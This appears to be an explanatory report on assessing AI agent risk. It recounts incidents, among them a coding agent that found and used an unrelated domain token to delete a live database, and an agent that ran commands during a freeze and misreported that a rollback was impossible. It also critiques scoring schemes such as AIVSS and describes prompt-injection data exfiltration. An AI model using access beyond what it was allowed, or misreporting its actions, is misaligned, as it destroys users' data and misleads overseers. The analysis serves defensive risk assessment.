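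In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs online courses, describes a data loss in February 2026. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure according to a "state file" listing what exists. The state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform began building duplicates of everything. While Claude was removing the duplicates, Grigorev gave it an archive of the old files. Claude unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with one that listed the live course platform. It then ran the command to destroy everything on the list. This deleted two and a half years of student work and the automatic snapshots. Amazon found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see and restored the data from it 24 hours after the deletion.

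The third case, in April 2026, involved PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in the staging environment, a copy used for testing, when it ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The agent searched for a token, found one that Crane had created for managing web domains, and used it to delete the live database and its backups with one request to the hosting company, Railway. Crane's newest usable backup was three months old, and on Saturday morning rental firms had no record of bookings for customers at the counter. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

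| Case | The agent's error | What its privileges allowed | What saved the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Ran commands during a freeze | Changes to the live database from a development session | A rollback that the agent had said wouldn't work |
| Grigorev | Acted on the wrong state file | Destruction of the whole platform, snapshots included | A hidden copy at Amazon |
| PocketOS | Assumed that the deletion would affect only the test copy | Immediate deletion anywhere in the account | Recovery by Railway |

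Each of these losses required both the error and the privilege, so responsibility can't be split between them by percentage. The assessor can instead change one and hold the other fixed. If PocketOS's token had covered only web domains, Railway would have refused the same request and the mistake would have gone unnoticed. If the agent had asked Crane first, the database would have survived that Friday, but the token would still have been in the file, where another agent or a thief could find it. The error and the agent's search for a token belong under likelihood, and the token itself belongs under severity. Because an agent may search for other credentials, narrowing the ones the company issues isn't enough if others remain within reach.

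Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation or environment. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower token types existed, but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. The disagreement hardly affects the risk estimate, because in both accounts the token on the disk could delete the database.

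Crane also publishes the agent's written confession, which lists the safety rules it broke. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked for an explanation produces a plausible one whether or not it matches what happened. Lemkin's agent was wrong about whether its actions could be reversed, which is much easier to check. An assessment shouldn't use an agent's claims about its own actions, or about whether someone can reverse them, unless another source supports them.

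The repairs mostly changed privilege and reversibility, and did not change the model. Railway (2026) now delays deletions made through its API by 48 hours, as it already did for deletions made on its website. Grigorev runs every Terraform command himself, keeps backups outside Terraform's control and restores one every night to check that it works. He also switched on deletion protection, but he notes that someone can switch it off from the command line. An agent with his credentials could do that, so the protection slows a mistake but doesn't make the worst outcome less severe.

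Replit now states in its documentation that its agent can't modify the live database. But it also states that when a user publishes an app, the agent's changes to the structure of the development database, which can include deleted tables, also apply to the live one. The agent can therefore still affect live data, and an assessor who checked only the agent's own permissions would miss this.

These cases became public because the people affected wrote about them, so they can't show how often such deletions happen. They are also weak evidence about the chance of recovery, because Grigorev and Crane both depended on the cloud provider finding data they couldn't recover themselves.

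### Whether agents should do only low-risk tasks

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May, a week after the PocketOS deletion. It was produced by six agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). The guidance advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

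Their advice on privilege is more detailed and hard to fault. Each agent should have its own identity and the narrowest permissions that its task needs. Credentials should expire when the job is done. Systems should check permissions at every request, and no agent should be able to change its own permissions. These measures would probably have prevented the PocketOS deletion, because the token would have expired after the domain changes, before the agent found it.

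The restriction to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks is more doubtful. Taken literally, it forbids both the email agent and the hospital's appointment agent, because business mail and health records are sensitive. It also fits badly with the rest of the document. The agencies recommend short-lived credentials for high-impact actions and human approval before an agent deletes critical records, but neither safeguard would be needed if agents did only low-risk tasks. They also recommend widening an agent's access in phases as evaluations justify it. The most sensible reading is that organisations should start with low-risk tasks, although the agencies don't specify what evidence would justify the next phase.

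A good argument for strictness is that organisations learn from mistakes only if they survive them, and they learn nothing useful from a staged rollout if the first serious error is permanent. The guidance is also partly for operators of critical infrastructure and defence systems, for whom a lost year of productivity is less harmful than a failed power grid.

But sensitivity is a poor measure of risk, so a ban on sensitive tasks can be too strict. Suppose a hospital agent sorts incoming letters into queues for clerks who are already allowed to read them all, and it cannot send or delete anything. The agent reads very sensitive data, but the worst it can do is put a letter in the wrong queue. That could delay treatment, so the hospital needs a way to find misplaced letters, though it can rule out a leak through the agent.

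The same rule is too lax elsewhere. Crane's agent was doing routine work on a test copy, and Grigorev's was helping to move a small website. Almost anyone would have called both tasks low-risk. The danger came from what the agents could reach, which the name of the task didn't reveal. A better rule would limit agents according to the worst permanent action in the trace, even when the task sounds harmless.

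### Permissions that are dangerous together

Some permissions cause little trouble separately but a great deal in combination. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which builds on the programmer Simon Willison's idea of a "lethal trifecta", names three properties that an agent may have:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs, such as mail from strangers.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
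- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

Meta's rule is that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse planted instructions, an agent should have at most two of three abilities within one session: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. With all three, an agent could read an attacker's planted instruction, find private data and send it to the attacker. An agent that needs all three should at least work under supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

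The email agent obeys about one planted instruction a year. Suppose a leaked archive costs the customers €200,000 and a single leaked conversation costs them €2,000. With all three properties, the expected loss is €200,000 a year. Without access to the archive, it falls to €2,000. If the agent sees only mail from trusted senders, the expected loss from planted instructions is close to zero. An assessor who estimated the effect of each property with the other two absent would find almost no effect, so ratings that treat modifiers as separate additions handle this case badly.

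The third way to satisfy the rule is to require a person's approval before anything goes out. But the rule sets no minimum catch rate for that person. If they caught only 14%, as Anthropic's testers did, the expected loss would still be €172,000. Meta acknowledges the problem and gives the example of a user who blindly confirms a warning.

Property C can also cover opening a web page, because this sends the page's address to whoever runs the site, and an agent can put private data into that address. The travel assistant in Meta's example is therefore not allowed to visit addresses it has constructed itself.

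Meta also says that the rule addresses the worst effects of planted instructions and doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. In the PocketOS case, by Crane's account, no stranger's text played any part in the deletion. The agent needed only access to a sensitive system (B) and the power to change it (C). Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes Meta's diagram of the rule as labelling the overlap of any two properties "Safe". That label is wrong for an agent that can delete a live database, and it could easily mislead readers who remember the diagram better than the text.

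The rule is also limited to one agent in one session. An email agent with A and B may pass a note to an accounts agent with B and C. Both agents comply with the rule, but a stranger's instruction can still reach the accounts agent through the email agent. The assessor should therefore apply the rule to the whole trace across both agents.

A company can also enforce a rule about this combination while the agent works. Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that asks for approval whenever an agent that has read data in a session is about to take an action that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list. They applied it to recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 runs where an attack had succeeded and they could identify the harmful action, the guard would have asked for approval every time, while a simpler rule based on reading and writing would have asked in only 18 of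 them. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have added nine requests to the simpler rule's 1,895.

All 11 extra catches came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible data leak. When the researchers counted these visits as ordinary reading, the guard did no better than the simpler rule. They also excluded 18 successful attacks because they couldn't tell which action was responsible. Nobody answered the guard's requests during the test. The results show that the guard can pause an agent at the right moment with little extra effort, but a careless reviewer would still let the data out.

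## Adding up points: AIVSS and other scoring schemes

Tracing what an agent can reach and estimating each serious scenario takes time, so a company with forty agents has to decide which to examine first. Scoring schemes are quicker. An assessor rates circumstances such as autonomy and tool access, and a formula turns the ratings into a number or a tier. AIVSS, from the software-security community OWASP, is the easiest scheme to test because it comes with ten worked examples.

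### What a CVSS score measures

AIVSS starts from a flaw's CVSS score, which runs from 0 to 10. For a base score in version 4.0, the assessor answers eleven questions. Five concern the attack: whether it can be carried out over the internet, how complex it is, whether it depends on special conditions, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether a user has to do something. Three cover whether the flawed system could leak data, have its data altered or stop working, and the last three cover the same effects on other systems.

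The base score combines a harm's severity with part of its likelihood, because a flaw scores higher if it is easy to exploit. It leaves out how many people will try the attack and what the data is worth to the company that holds it.

Scores up to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or above Critical. A single answer can move a flaw across a boundary. Two of OWASP's examples differ in only one of their eleven answers. The attacker needs an ordinary account in the first, which scores 8.7, and no account in the second, which scores 9.3.

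### How AIVSS raises the score

OWASP argues that an agent's abilities amplify ordinary flaws. Its example is a database flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0, which is dangerous in a reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. AIVSS represents the difference with ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026.

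The last two columns below show the scores in two of the worked examples. In the first, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers. In the second, an attacker sends instructions to a public-facing agent that can run code, and the agent infects the company's internal systems.

| Factor | Scores 0 if | Scores 1 if | Goal manipulation | Tool misuse |
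|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is always in the loop | The agent acts alone on live or critical systems | 0.5 | 1 |
| Tools | It has read-only tools or none | It has broad, powerful tools | 0 | 1 |
| Language | It accepts only structured input | Plain-language prompts drive its actions | 1 | 1 |
| Context | It ignores its surroundings | Broad signals drive its decisions | 1 | 1 |
| Non-determinism | It always does the same thing | Its behaviour varies a lot, with weak limits | 1 | 1 |
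| Opacity | Logs explain every action | Nobody can trace why it acted | 1 | 1 |
| Persistence | It has no memory | It remembers across sessions | 1 | 0.5 |
| Identity | It has one fixed account | It can take on other roles | 0 | 1 |
| Multi-agent | It works alone | It works in a complex group of agents | 0 | 1 |
| Self-modification | Its set-up is fixed | It can change its tools or run its own code | 1 | 0.5 |
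| Sum | | | 6.5 | 9.0 |

The assessor then calculates an uplift, which AIVSS calls the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS), and adds it to the CVSS score:

AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if someone has published a working method, and 0.50 if the attack is only theoretical. The default is 0.97, since an attack written in plain language takes little work to reuse. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or no protection, 0.83 for partial protection, and 0.67 for strong, validated protection. Its default is 1.00.

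In the goal-manipulation example, the CVSS score is 2.1, which is 7.9 below the maximum. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, which raises the score to 7.1 and moves the flaw from Low to High. In the tool-misuse example, the CVSS score is already 9.4, so the uplift is only 0.6 × 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.52 and the score rises to 9.9.

### Changing the ratings

The checks below put other ratings into OWASP's formula, and OWASP doesn't publish them. Suppose the company in the tool-misuse example has a person approve every action, so autonomy falls from 1 to 0. The uplift drops from 0.52 to 0.47, and the score still rounds to 9.9. Even if all ten factors fell to zero, the score would be 9.4, which is also Critical.

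The goal-manipulation score is much more sensitive to the factors. Lowering autonomy from 0.5 to 0 reduces it from 7.1 to 6.7, which is Medium. A full point on any factor changes the score by 0.77 in this example and 0.06 in the other, because the factors only fill the gap between the CVSS score and 10. Restraining an agent therefore lowers its AIVSS score least when the underlying flaw is most severe.

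The same formula compresses scores toward the top of the scale. Across the ten examples, CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4, with three flaws rated Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. AIVSS scores range from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven Critical and three High. AIVSS is therefore less useful than CVSS for deciding what to fix first.

This is partly because the examples have factor sums from 6.5 to 9.5, so none of them involves a well-restrained agent. AIVSS can separate agents that differ more. A flaw with a CVSS score of 6.0 would score 6.4 in an agent with a factor sum of 1, while a flaw with a CVSS score of 4.0 would score 9.2 in an agent with a sum of 9.

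The uplift changes the order of only one of the 45 pairs among the ten examples, although OWASP says it can significantly reshuffle the order of findings. Identity impersonation scores higher than cascading failures on CVSS (7.4 against 7.1) but lower on AIVSS (9.3 against 9.4). Both AIVSS scores are Critical, and OWASP advises treating scores in the same band as equal, so this change shouldn't affect what a team does.

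### The mitigation factor

The mitigation factor has a far larger effect than any of the ten traits. Strong mitigation lowers the tool-misuse score from 9.9 to 6.6. For the company that has added human approval, the score falls by only 0.06 if the assessor records approval as lower autonomy, but by 3.3 if the assessor records it as strong mitigation.

Since no score can exceed 10 before this step, strong mitigation caps every flaw's score at 6.7, so none can be rated above Medium. Partial mitigation caps the score at 8.3, so no partially protected flaw can be rated Critical. OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor for the final score, but the final score can be lower, as in the drop from a CVSS score of 9.4 to 6.6.

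One of the ten examples is an agent that shuts down a city's water supply because malware has fed it false data. It scores 9.2 without mitigation and 6.1, or Medium, with strong mitigation. Whether Medium is right depends on how often the protection fails, which the mitigation factor doesn't measure. An assessor who considers both strong would give 0.67 to protection that stops 75% of attacks and to protection that stops 99.9%, although the first lets through 250 times as many.

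OWASP calls 0.67 provisional. The scheme's designers agreed on the number and plan to adjust it when organisations report how well mitigations work. They set a lower limit because they doubt that any protection can remove the risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour. This caution is sensible, but the multiplier also reduces the CVSS part of the score.

### What the ten factors count

Some circumstances are counted twice in the score. In the tool-misuse example, the CVSS answers record high damage to other systems because the agent has access to internal development tools, and the tools factor is 1 for the same reason. The double counting adds only 0.06 in this example, but it would add more for a flaw with a lower CVSS score.

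In other examples, a factor counts the flaw a second time. In one, an agent's logs are missing or wrong. CVSS already scores this flaw, and it is also the reason the agent gets an opacity score of 1. Without that point, the result would be 7.8 instead of 8.3. Opacity is 1 in all ten examples, so in practice it raises every score without distinguishing one agent from another.

The factors also have equal weight, and each adds the same amount whatever the others are. The formula therefore can't show that the email agent's exposure to strangers' mail, access to the archive and permission to send are dangerous mainly in combination.

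None of the ten factors covers the volume of use, the number of people affected or whether anyone can undo the action. An agent that answers 50 questions a day gets the same score as an otherwise identical agent that answers 50,000.

The additive form also causes a problem at the bottom of the scale. A CVSS score of 0 means a flaw does no damage to any system, but with the factors from the goal-manipulation example, AIVSS would still raise the score to 6.3. An assessor would presumably discard such a finding before scoring it, but a risk formula should give zero without relying on that step.

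### The case for AIVSS

OWASP acknowledges some of these limits, warning that AIVSS scores are ordinal. It tells assessors not to average them, to read the band instead of the decimal, and to use the result as one of many inputs. This advice helps, but it makes the band boundaries more important, because scores of 7.0 and 8.9 then count as equal while 6.8 and 7.2 do not. The boundaries come from CVSS, even though OWASP says AIVSS and CVSS scores aren't directly comparable.

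A better defence is that the steps of the calculation are more useful than the total. When a low CVSS score gets a large uplift, OWASP tells the company to restrict the agent instead of concentrating on the technical flaw. The company can then use the list of factors to decide what to restrict. For the assistant whose goal an attacker can shift, the company could shorten the assistant's memory or stop it from changing its own settings. If the company had seen only the CVSS score of 2.1, it would probably have put the problem at the bottom of its queue.

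The checks above also hold the CVSS score fixed, so they understate the effect of changing an agent's tools. OWASP tells assessors to rate damage to other systems according to everything the agent can reach, so removing a tool should lower the CVSS score as well as the tools factor. OWASP's two examples give a rough idea of the size of this effect. In both, an attacker misleads an agent through conversation. The agent with code tools has a CVSS score of 9.4 and the one without tools has 2.1, although part of the difference is due to the second attack being harder to carry out.

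An assessor who uses AIVSS should therefore rescore CVSS after every change of permissions. Privilege then affects the result mainly through the CVSS score, which is appropriate because privilege sets the limit on how much damage the system can do. Rescoring makes no similar correction for autonomy unless the assessor can justify a change in how hard the attack is.

### GovTech's ARC: two ratings and two thresholds

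Two unrelated frameworks are called ARC. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes one of them, the Agentic Risk & Capability framework from Singapore's GovTech. The framework starts with the agent's capabilities, such as running code or making payments, and links each to possible risks in a register. A team rates each risk's impact and likelihood separately from 1 to 5. It keeps only the risks for which both ratings reach the organisation's chosen minimums, then applies the register's recommended controls.

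The first example is an agent that searches the web and writes research reports. The register lists 38 risks for it. One is that a malicious website plants instructions, which scores 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood. The fictional company keeps only risks that score at least 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Ten risks, including this one, meet that threshold, and they lead to 17 controls. The second example is an agent that builds web apps for people who can't program, and 25 of its 48 risks remain.

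The second agent is probably riskier, but the two counts don't prove it. Khoo and colleagues point out that its company also has a lower threshold, which keeps more risks. The register also splits some dangers into several entries. For example, when GovTech applies the framework to a fact-checking agent, it reduces 35 risks to six, but four of those are ways for someone to plant instructions: through a poorly trained model, an unprotected tool, a website or a file.

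Keeping the two ratings separate lets a reader see whether a risk scored high because it is harmful or because it is likely, and each rating comes with a written reason. But the likelihood scale has no unit of time or use. Khoo and colleagues rate the likelihood that the app builder deletes files or database tables as 4 out of 5, yet describe such failures as relatively rare. Both can be true if the rating is per year and "rare" is per task.

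The thresholds can also drop the wrong risks. The company with the research agent would discard a risk rated 5 for impact and 3 for likelihood, even if it would be catastrophic. An organisation using the framework should add a rule against discarding any risk with the top impact rating because of its likelihood alone.

GovTech's fact-checking example introduces another ambiguity by showing each assessment as impact times likelihood and the threshold as 3 × 3. A reader could think a risk needs a product above 9 to stay. A risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2 would then stay because its product is 10, but two separate thresholds of 3 would remove it. Both readings keep the same six risks in this example, so the difference is easy to miss.

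### TrustX's ARC: the highest rating decides

The other ARC comes from the Responsible AI Institute. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, have assessors rate an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, data sensitivity and reversibility. They also place it on Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy. The agent's tier depends on these rules:

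- High risk, if any dimension scores 3 or the agent is at autonomy level 5.
- Medium risk, if the highest score is 2 or the average is at least 1.5.
- Low risk, if every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.

For example, an agent that helps people make decisions averages only 1.42, but it is rated High risk because it handles regulated data and so scores 3 for data sensitivity. Liu and colleagues designed the rule to produce this result, arguing that no number of harmless properties should offset a dangerous one.

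The average never changes an agent's tier, although they also say that it separates Medium from Low. An average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or 3, and that score already puts the agent in Medium or High.

The framework distinguishes between agents less finely than its three tiers suggest. Of the seven types of agent that Liu and colleagues score, four are High, three are Medium and none is Low. Memory within a single session scores 2, so any agent that remembers the start of a conversation is at least Medium. A tool that only suggests code as a programmer types is rated Medium, although another of their tables lists Tier 1, the lowest, as the expected tier for this kind of tool.

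Liu and colleagues' score for a transaction agent is more worrying. They describe transaction agents as carrying out purchases and payments, and the rubric gives an agent that can fully execute transactions a 3 for action authority. Yet their example agent scores 1, the rating for agents that can only read or advise. That makes it Medium risk, below the agent that only helps people decide, whereas a 3 would make it High. They note that Medium is arguably the lowest acceptable tier for such an agent.

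Taking the highest rating avoids adding numbers that have no common unit. It also prevents eleven low ratings from offsetting a high one for full access to a payment system. But it treats every 3 alike. The hospital agent that sorts letters and can't send or delete anything would score 3 for health data, which puts it in the same tier as an agent that can wipe a live database. Liu and colleagues accept that the rule may be too strict, but reply that early warnings help developers build products that last. That may be true, but the rule doesn't help a company whose agents are nearly all rated High decide which to address first.

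### A materiality score for financial agents

*Recursive Governance* is meant for banks, which use "materiality" to mean how much depends on a model. Its score combines the impact scale (I), from 1 to 10, and the autonomy scale (A), from 1 to 5, with a tool score (T):

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

Each tool that reads internal data adds 0.5 to T, and each that reads external data adds 1. A tool that makes reversible changes adds 2.5, and one that makes irreversible changes adds 5. T cannot exceed 20. An agent with R of at least 28.5 is in Tier 1, the strictest, and one with R below 15.2 is in Tier 3.

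| Agent | I | A | T | R | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executes trades | 10 | 5 | 13.0 | 35.2 | 1 |
| Reports on capital | 10 | 4 | 12.5 | 29.0 | 1 |
| Indexes logs with 60 read-only tools | 2 | 1 | 20.0 | 9.2 | 3 |
| Makes wire transfers, each approved by a person (invented) | 9 | 1 | 20.0 | 13.4 | 3 |

Multiplying impact by autonomy is better than adding them, because extra autonomy then raises the score more when an agent's mistakes would do more harm. The cap on T also prevents the log indexer from getting a large score just for having 60 harmless tools.

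The cap also removes the distinction between a few dangerous tools and many less dangerous ones. Four tools that can each make irreversible payments reach 20, and so do 40 tools that only read internal data. The invented agent in the last row, which moves money, therefore gets the same tool score as the log indexer. It falls in Tier 3, for which *Recursive Governance* requires only checks on the agent's outputs. Tier 1 agents also have to pass tests with planted instructions. The invented agent would not have to take those tests because a person approves each transfer, yet in Anthropic's experiment people refused only 14% of dangerous requests.

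The framework proves that an agent with nothing but tools stays in Tier 3, because tools add at most 8 points and Tier 2 requires 15.2. It claims to prove more, that the number of tools alone can never lift an agent's tier. But tools can lift an agent that is already close to a boundary. Without its tools, the agent that reports on capital would score 24 and be in Tier 2. Twenty-five read-only internal tools would be enough to give it the 12.5 it needs to reach Tier 1.

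### Why sums and products of ratings mislead

Ratings such as "none", "partial" and "full" are ordinal, so the numbers attached to them are a choice. AIVSS scores "partial" as 0.5, but 0.4 would preserve the order equally well. With 0.4, identity impersonation scores 9.3 and cascading failures 9.2, which puts them back in their CVSS order. They were the only pair among the ten examples that had changed places. That change came from the choice of 0.5, so a security team can't learn anything about the two agents from it.

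Multiplying scores has the same weakness. In the materiality score, autonomy level 4 counts twice as much as level 2. At level 2, a person can intervene before an action takes effect, while at level 4 nobody reviews routine actions. The numbers only rank the levels, so moving from level 2 to level 4 might make a loss twice as likely or fifty times as likely.

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such a grid can give the larger of two risks the lower rating, because each box covers a wide range of values.

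Suppose a company defines likelihood 2 as 10–30% a year and likelihood 3 as 30–50%. Impact 3 means a loss of €10,000 to €100,000, and impact 4 means €100,000 to €1 million. Two risks of the same agent might then look like this:

| | Likelihood | Loss | Expected loss a year | Ratings | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong invoices | 32% | €12,000 | €3,840 | 3 and 3 | 9 |
| Leaked contracts | 28% | €900,000 | €252,000 | 2 and 4 | 8 |

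The leak's expected cost is about 66 times that of the invoices, but the invoices get the higher product. Two separate thresholds of 3 would keep the invoices and drop the leak. Narrower scoring ranges would reduce such errors, but an assessor who can place a risk in a narrow range could usually estimate it directly.

Cox also found that a risk matrix can do worse than random guessing when severe harms are rarer than mild ones. Many agents fit that pattern, making small mistakes every week and occasionally deleting a database.

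### When two assessors disagree

A formula gives consistent results only if people enter the same ratings. Liu and colleagues name subjective scoring as a main limitation of their framework, and the scoring of the transaction agent suggests that even a rubric's designers can depart from it. Waghmare and Sufi had the same problem with ratings of reversibility.

AIVSS leaves room for similar disagreement. In the goal-manipulation example, the agent gets 1 for self-modification because the attacker's conversation changes its goal. Under the rubric, an agent should get 1 only if it can alter its tools or control flow, or run code it has written, and 0.5 if it can change only its own instructions. A second assessor could reasonably choose 0.5, which would lower the score from 7.1 to 6.7 and the flaw's rating from High to Medium.

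In December 2025, OWASP asked its contributors to rank the ten risk categories by severity. They put goal manipulation among the top three, but it has the lowest score in the worked examples. The two results aren't strictly comparable, since each example covers one scenario and the goal manipulation example involves an agent without tools. Still, anyone who read the ten scores as a ranking of the categories would contradict the experts who helped write the scheme.

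The average ratings in the survey differed by no more than 31% of the possible range. OWASP takes this as a sign that the risks are closely linked and as support for a weighted score. But averages also bunch together when people disagree, and the AIVSS formula gives all ten factors the same weight.

Before relying on a scheme, an organisation can measure how much its raters disagree. Two people score the same five agents separately, then compare the ratings that differ. If their disagreements often move an agent to another band, the rubric needs clearer examples before the organisation uses the bands to make decisions.

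### Decision trees

A decision tree replaces the arithmetic with questions. The assessor answers them in order, and each answer leads to another question or to an action. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses such trees for software flaws. Different parties use different trees, because the company that writes a program and the company that runs it have different decisions to make.

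For the email agent's tendency to follow planted instructions, a small tree might look like this:

| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Can strangers put text in front of the agent? | Fix the flaw in the next routine update | Go to the next question |
| Can the agent send anything outside without approval? | Measure how many bad drafts the worker catches | Go to the next question |
| Can it read anything that would seriously harm a customer if it leaked? | Fix the flaw within a month | Withdraw one of the three permissions today |

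Unlike a sum, the tree accounts for how the factors combine. Access to the archive leads to urgent action only if strangers can reach the agent and the agent can send data out. Anyone who disagrees with the result can point to the answer that caused it, and the company doesn't have to interpret a number such as 7.1.

The tree's second question treats any approval as enough, so the company still has to find out whether the worker catches bad drafts. Every question in a tree also needs a cut-off, and a tree doesn't rank two agents that reach the same action. A tree that asked about all ten AIVSS factors, with three answers each, would have 59,049 paths, so designers have to choose the few questions that matter most.

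OWASP is working with partners in industry and universities to draft an SSVC method for agents. It intends the method's decision trees to be used alongside AIVSS, turning severity bands into decisions about what to repair. If the severity band is one of the questions in a tree, seven of the ten examples would have the same answer, because their scores are crowded at the top of the scale. Asking directly about approval, reach and reversibility would provide more information for the decision.

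## Multiplying frequencies and probabilities

A company can use a decision tree to decide whether to restrict an agent, but not to estimate how much the restriction is worth. For that, the assessor needs to know how often something goes wrong, how probable each later step is, and how much the harm costs. The assessor multiplies these quantities to estimate the risk, and a risk modifier changes one of them.

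### Conditional modifiers in process safety

Chemical engineers use layer of protection analysis to estimate the risk of accidents such as fires and toxic leaks. They start with the frequency of an event that could lead to an accident and multiply it by the probability that each protection fails. They then multiply by "conditional modifiers", the probabilities that the other circumstances needed for the harm are present. These are usually the probabilities that a leak ignites, that someone is nearby, and that the accident injures or kills that person.

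Suppose a fuel tank can overflow. The values here are invented.

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| The level control fails and the tank starts to overfill | 0.1 a year |
| The automatic shutdown fails | 0.01 |
| The spilled fuel ignites | 0.3 |
| Someone is nearby | 0.2 |
| The fire kills that person | 0.5 |

The product is 0.00003 deaths a year, or one in about 33,000 years.

A conditional modifier is narrower than a risk modifier. It is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, and multiplying by another one can only lower the estimate or leave it unchanged. Process safety specialists therefore warn against optimistic values. If three modifiers are each half their true value, each may look reasonable, but the resulting estimate is one-eighth of what it should be.

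For example, the probability that matters for "someone is nearby" is the probability during an overflow. It may be close to 1, because an overfilling tank sets off an alarm and someone goes to look. An engineer who estimates it from the hours that staff spend near the tank in a normal week might get 0.2.

The other common warning is that multiplying can underestimate the risk when failures share a cause. Suppose the level control and the shutdown read the same sensor, and a stuck sensor causes half of the control failures. In those cases the shutdown can't work either, so the tank spills 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0505 times a year. The table implies 0.001, which is about 50 times too low.

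An AI agent and its reviewer share a cause of failure when the reviewer relies on the agent's own account of an action.

### A refund agent

In this example, which uses illustrative inputs, a company's AI agent handles refund requests. The agent does 2,000 tasks a day, or 730,000 a year, and pays out money by mistake in 1 of every 5,000. The company recovers the money in half of these cases, and each of the others costs it $2,000.

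The expected loss per year is

N × p × u × (1 − c) × L

where N is the number of tasks, p the probability of an error, u the share of errors that the company can't recover, c the reviewer's catch rate, and L the loss from each unrecovered error. With no reviewer, c is zero and the loss is 730,000 × 1/5,000 × 0.5 × $2,000, or $146,000.

The company is considering two controls: having a person review every refund, or preventing the agent from paying more than $200.

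| Option | Unrecovered errors a year | Loss from each | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 73 | $2,000 | $146,000 |
| Review that catches 80% | 14.6 | $2,000 | $29,200 |
| Review that catches 20% | 58.4 | $2,000 | $116,800 |
| $200 cap, no review | 73 | $200 | $14,600 |

The value of review depends heavily on its catch rate, which the company probably doesn't know. It can still choose between these options, because review beats the cap only if it catches more than 90% of errors. In the experiments on approval prompts described earlier, people stopped between 14% and 76% of bad requests.

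At 30 seconds a task, review would also take about 6,080 hours a year. If an hour costs the company $30, review would cost $182,500 a year, more than the whole loss it could prevent. The cap saves $131,400, so it is worth having unless handling legitimate refunds above $200 in some other way costs the company more than that.

How much the cap saves also depends on what happens to the part of a refund above $200. If a confused agent can send the same customer ten refunds of $200, the cap saves nothing, so it should apply to the total per customer. The company could also lose most of the benefit by passing the remainder to a careless approver. If the agent pays the first $200 and a person stops only 20% of the wrong payments above that, each error costs on average $200 + 0.8 × $1,800 = $1,640. The yearly total is then $119,720, slightly more than with careless review and no cap.

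### Ranges instead of single values

A company that hasn't run the agent yet can't know that it errs in exactly 1 of 5,000 tasks. It may be able to give ranges, such as these:

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Share of errors that it can't recover | 30% | 70% |
| Loss from each unrecovered error | $500 | $5,000 |

Without a control, multiplying the low values gives a loss of about $5,500 a year, and multiplying the high values gives about $2.6 million. Both results are improbable because all three inputs would have to be at their extremes at once.

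Assessors usually handle this with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each input from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. In a case this simple, a formula gives the same answer. Suppose the company is 90% sure of each range, the inputs vary independently, and each follows a lognormal distribution, which treats half and double the middle value as equally likely. The yearly loss then has a 90% chance of falling between about $17,000 and $820,000. The median is $118,000, but a few very bad combinations raise the average to $236,000.

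Even with a range that wide, the company can compare the two controls, because the agent makes the same errors under either one. The error rate and the share of errors the company can't recover therefore affect both options equally. For each unrecovered error, the company loses $200 with the cap and L × (1 − c) with review, so review is better only if c is above 1 − $200/L.

| Loss from each unrecovered error | Catch rate above which review beats the cap |
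|---|---|
| $500 | 60% |
| $2,000 | 90% |
| $5,000 | 96% |

The ranking changes if wrong refunds are small and reviewers catch most of them. At $500 per error and a catch rate of 80%, the company loses an average of $100 per error with review and $200 with the cap, before counting the reviewers' wages. To choose between the controls, the company should first find out how large its wrong refunds tend to be, which its existing records may show.

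The error rate matters for a different decision, whether to pay for review at all. With the other inputs at their original values, review that catches 80% of errors saves $584,000 a year if the agent errs in 1 of 1,000 tasks, and $29,200 if it errs in 1 of 20,000. Only the first saving would cover the $182,500 in wages.

### When the factors depend on each other

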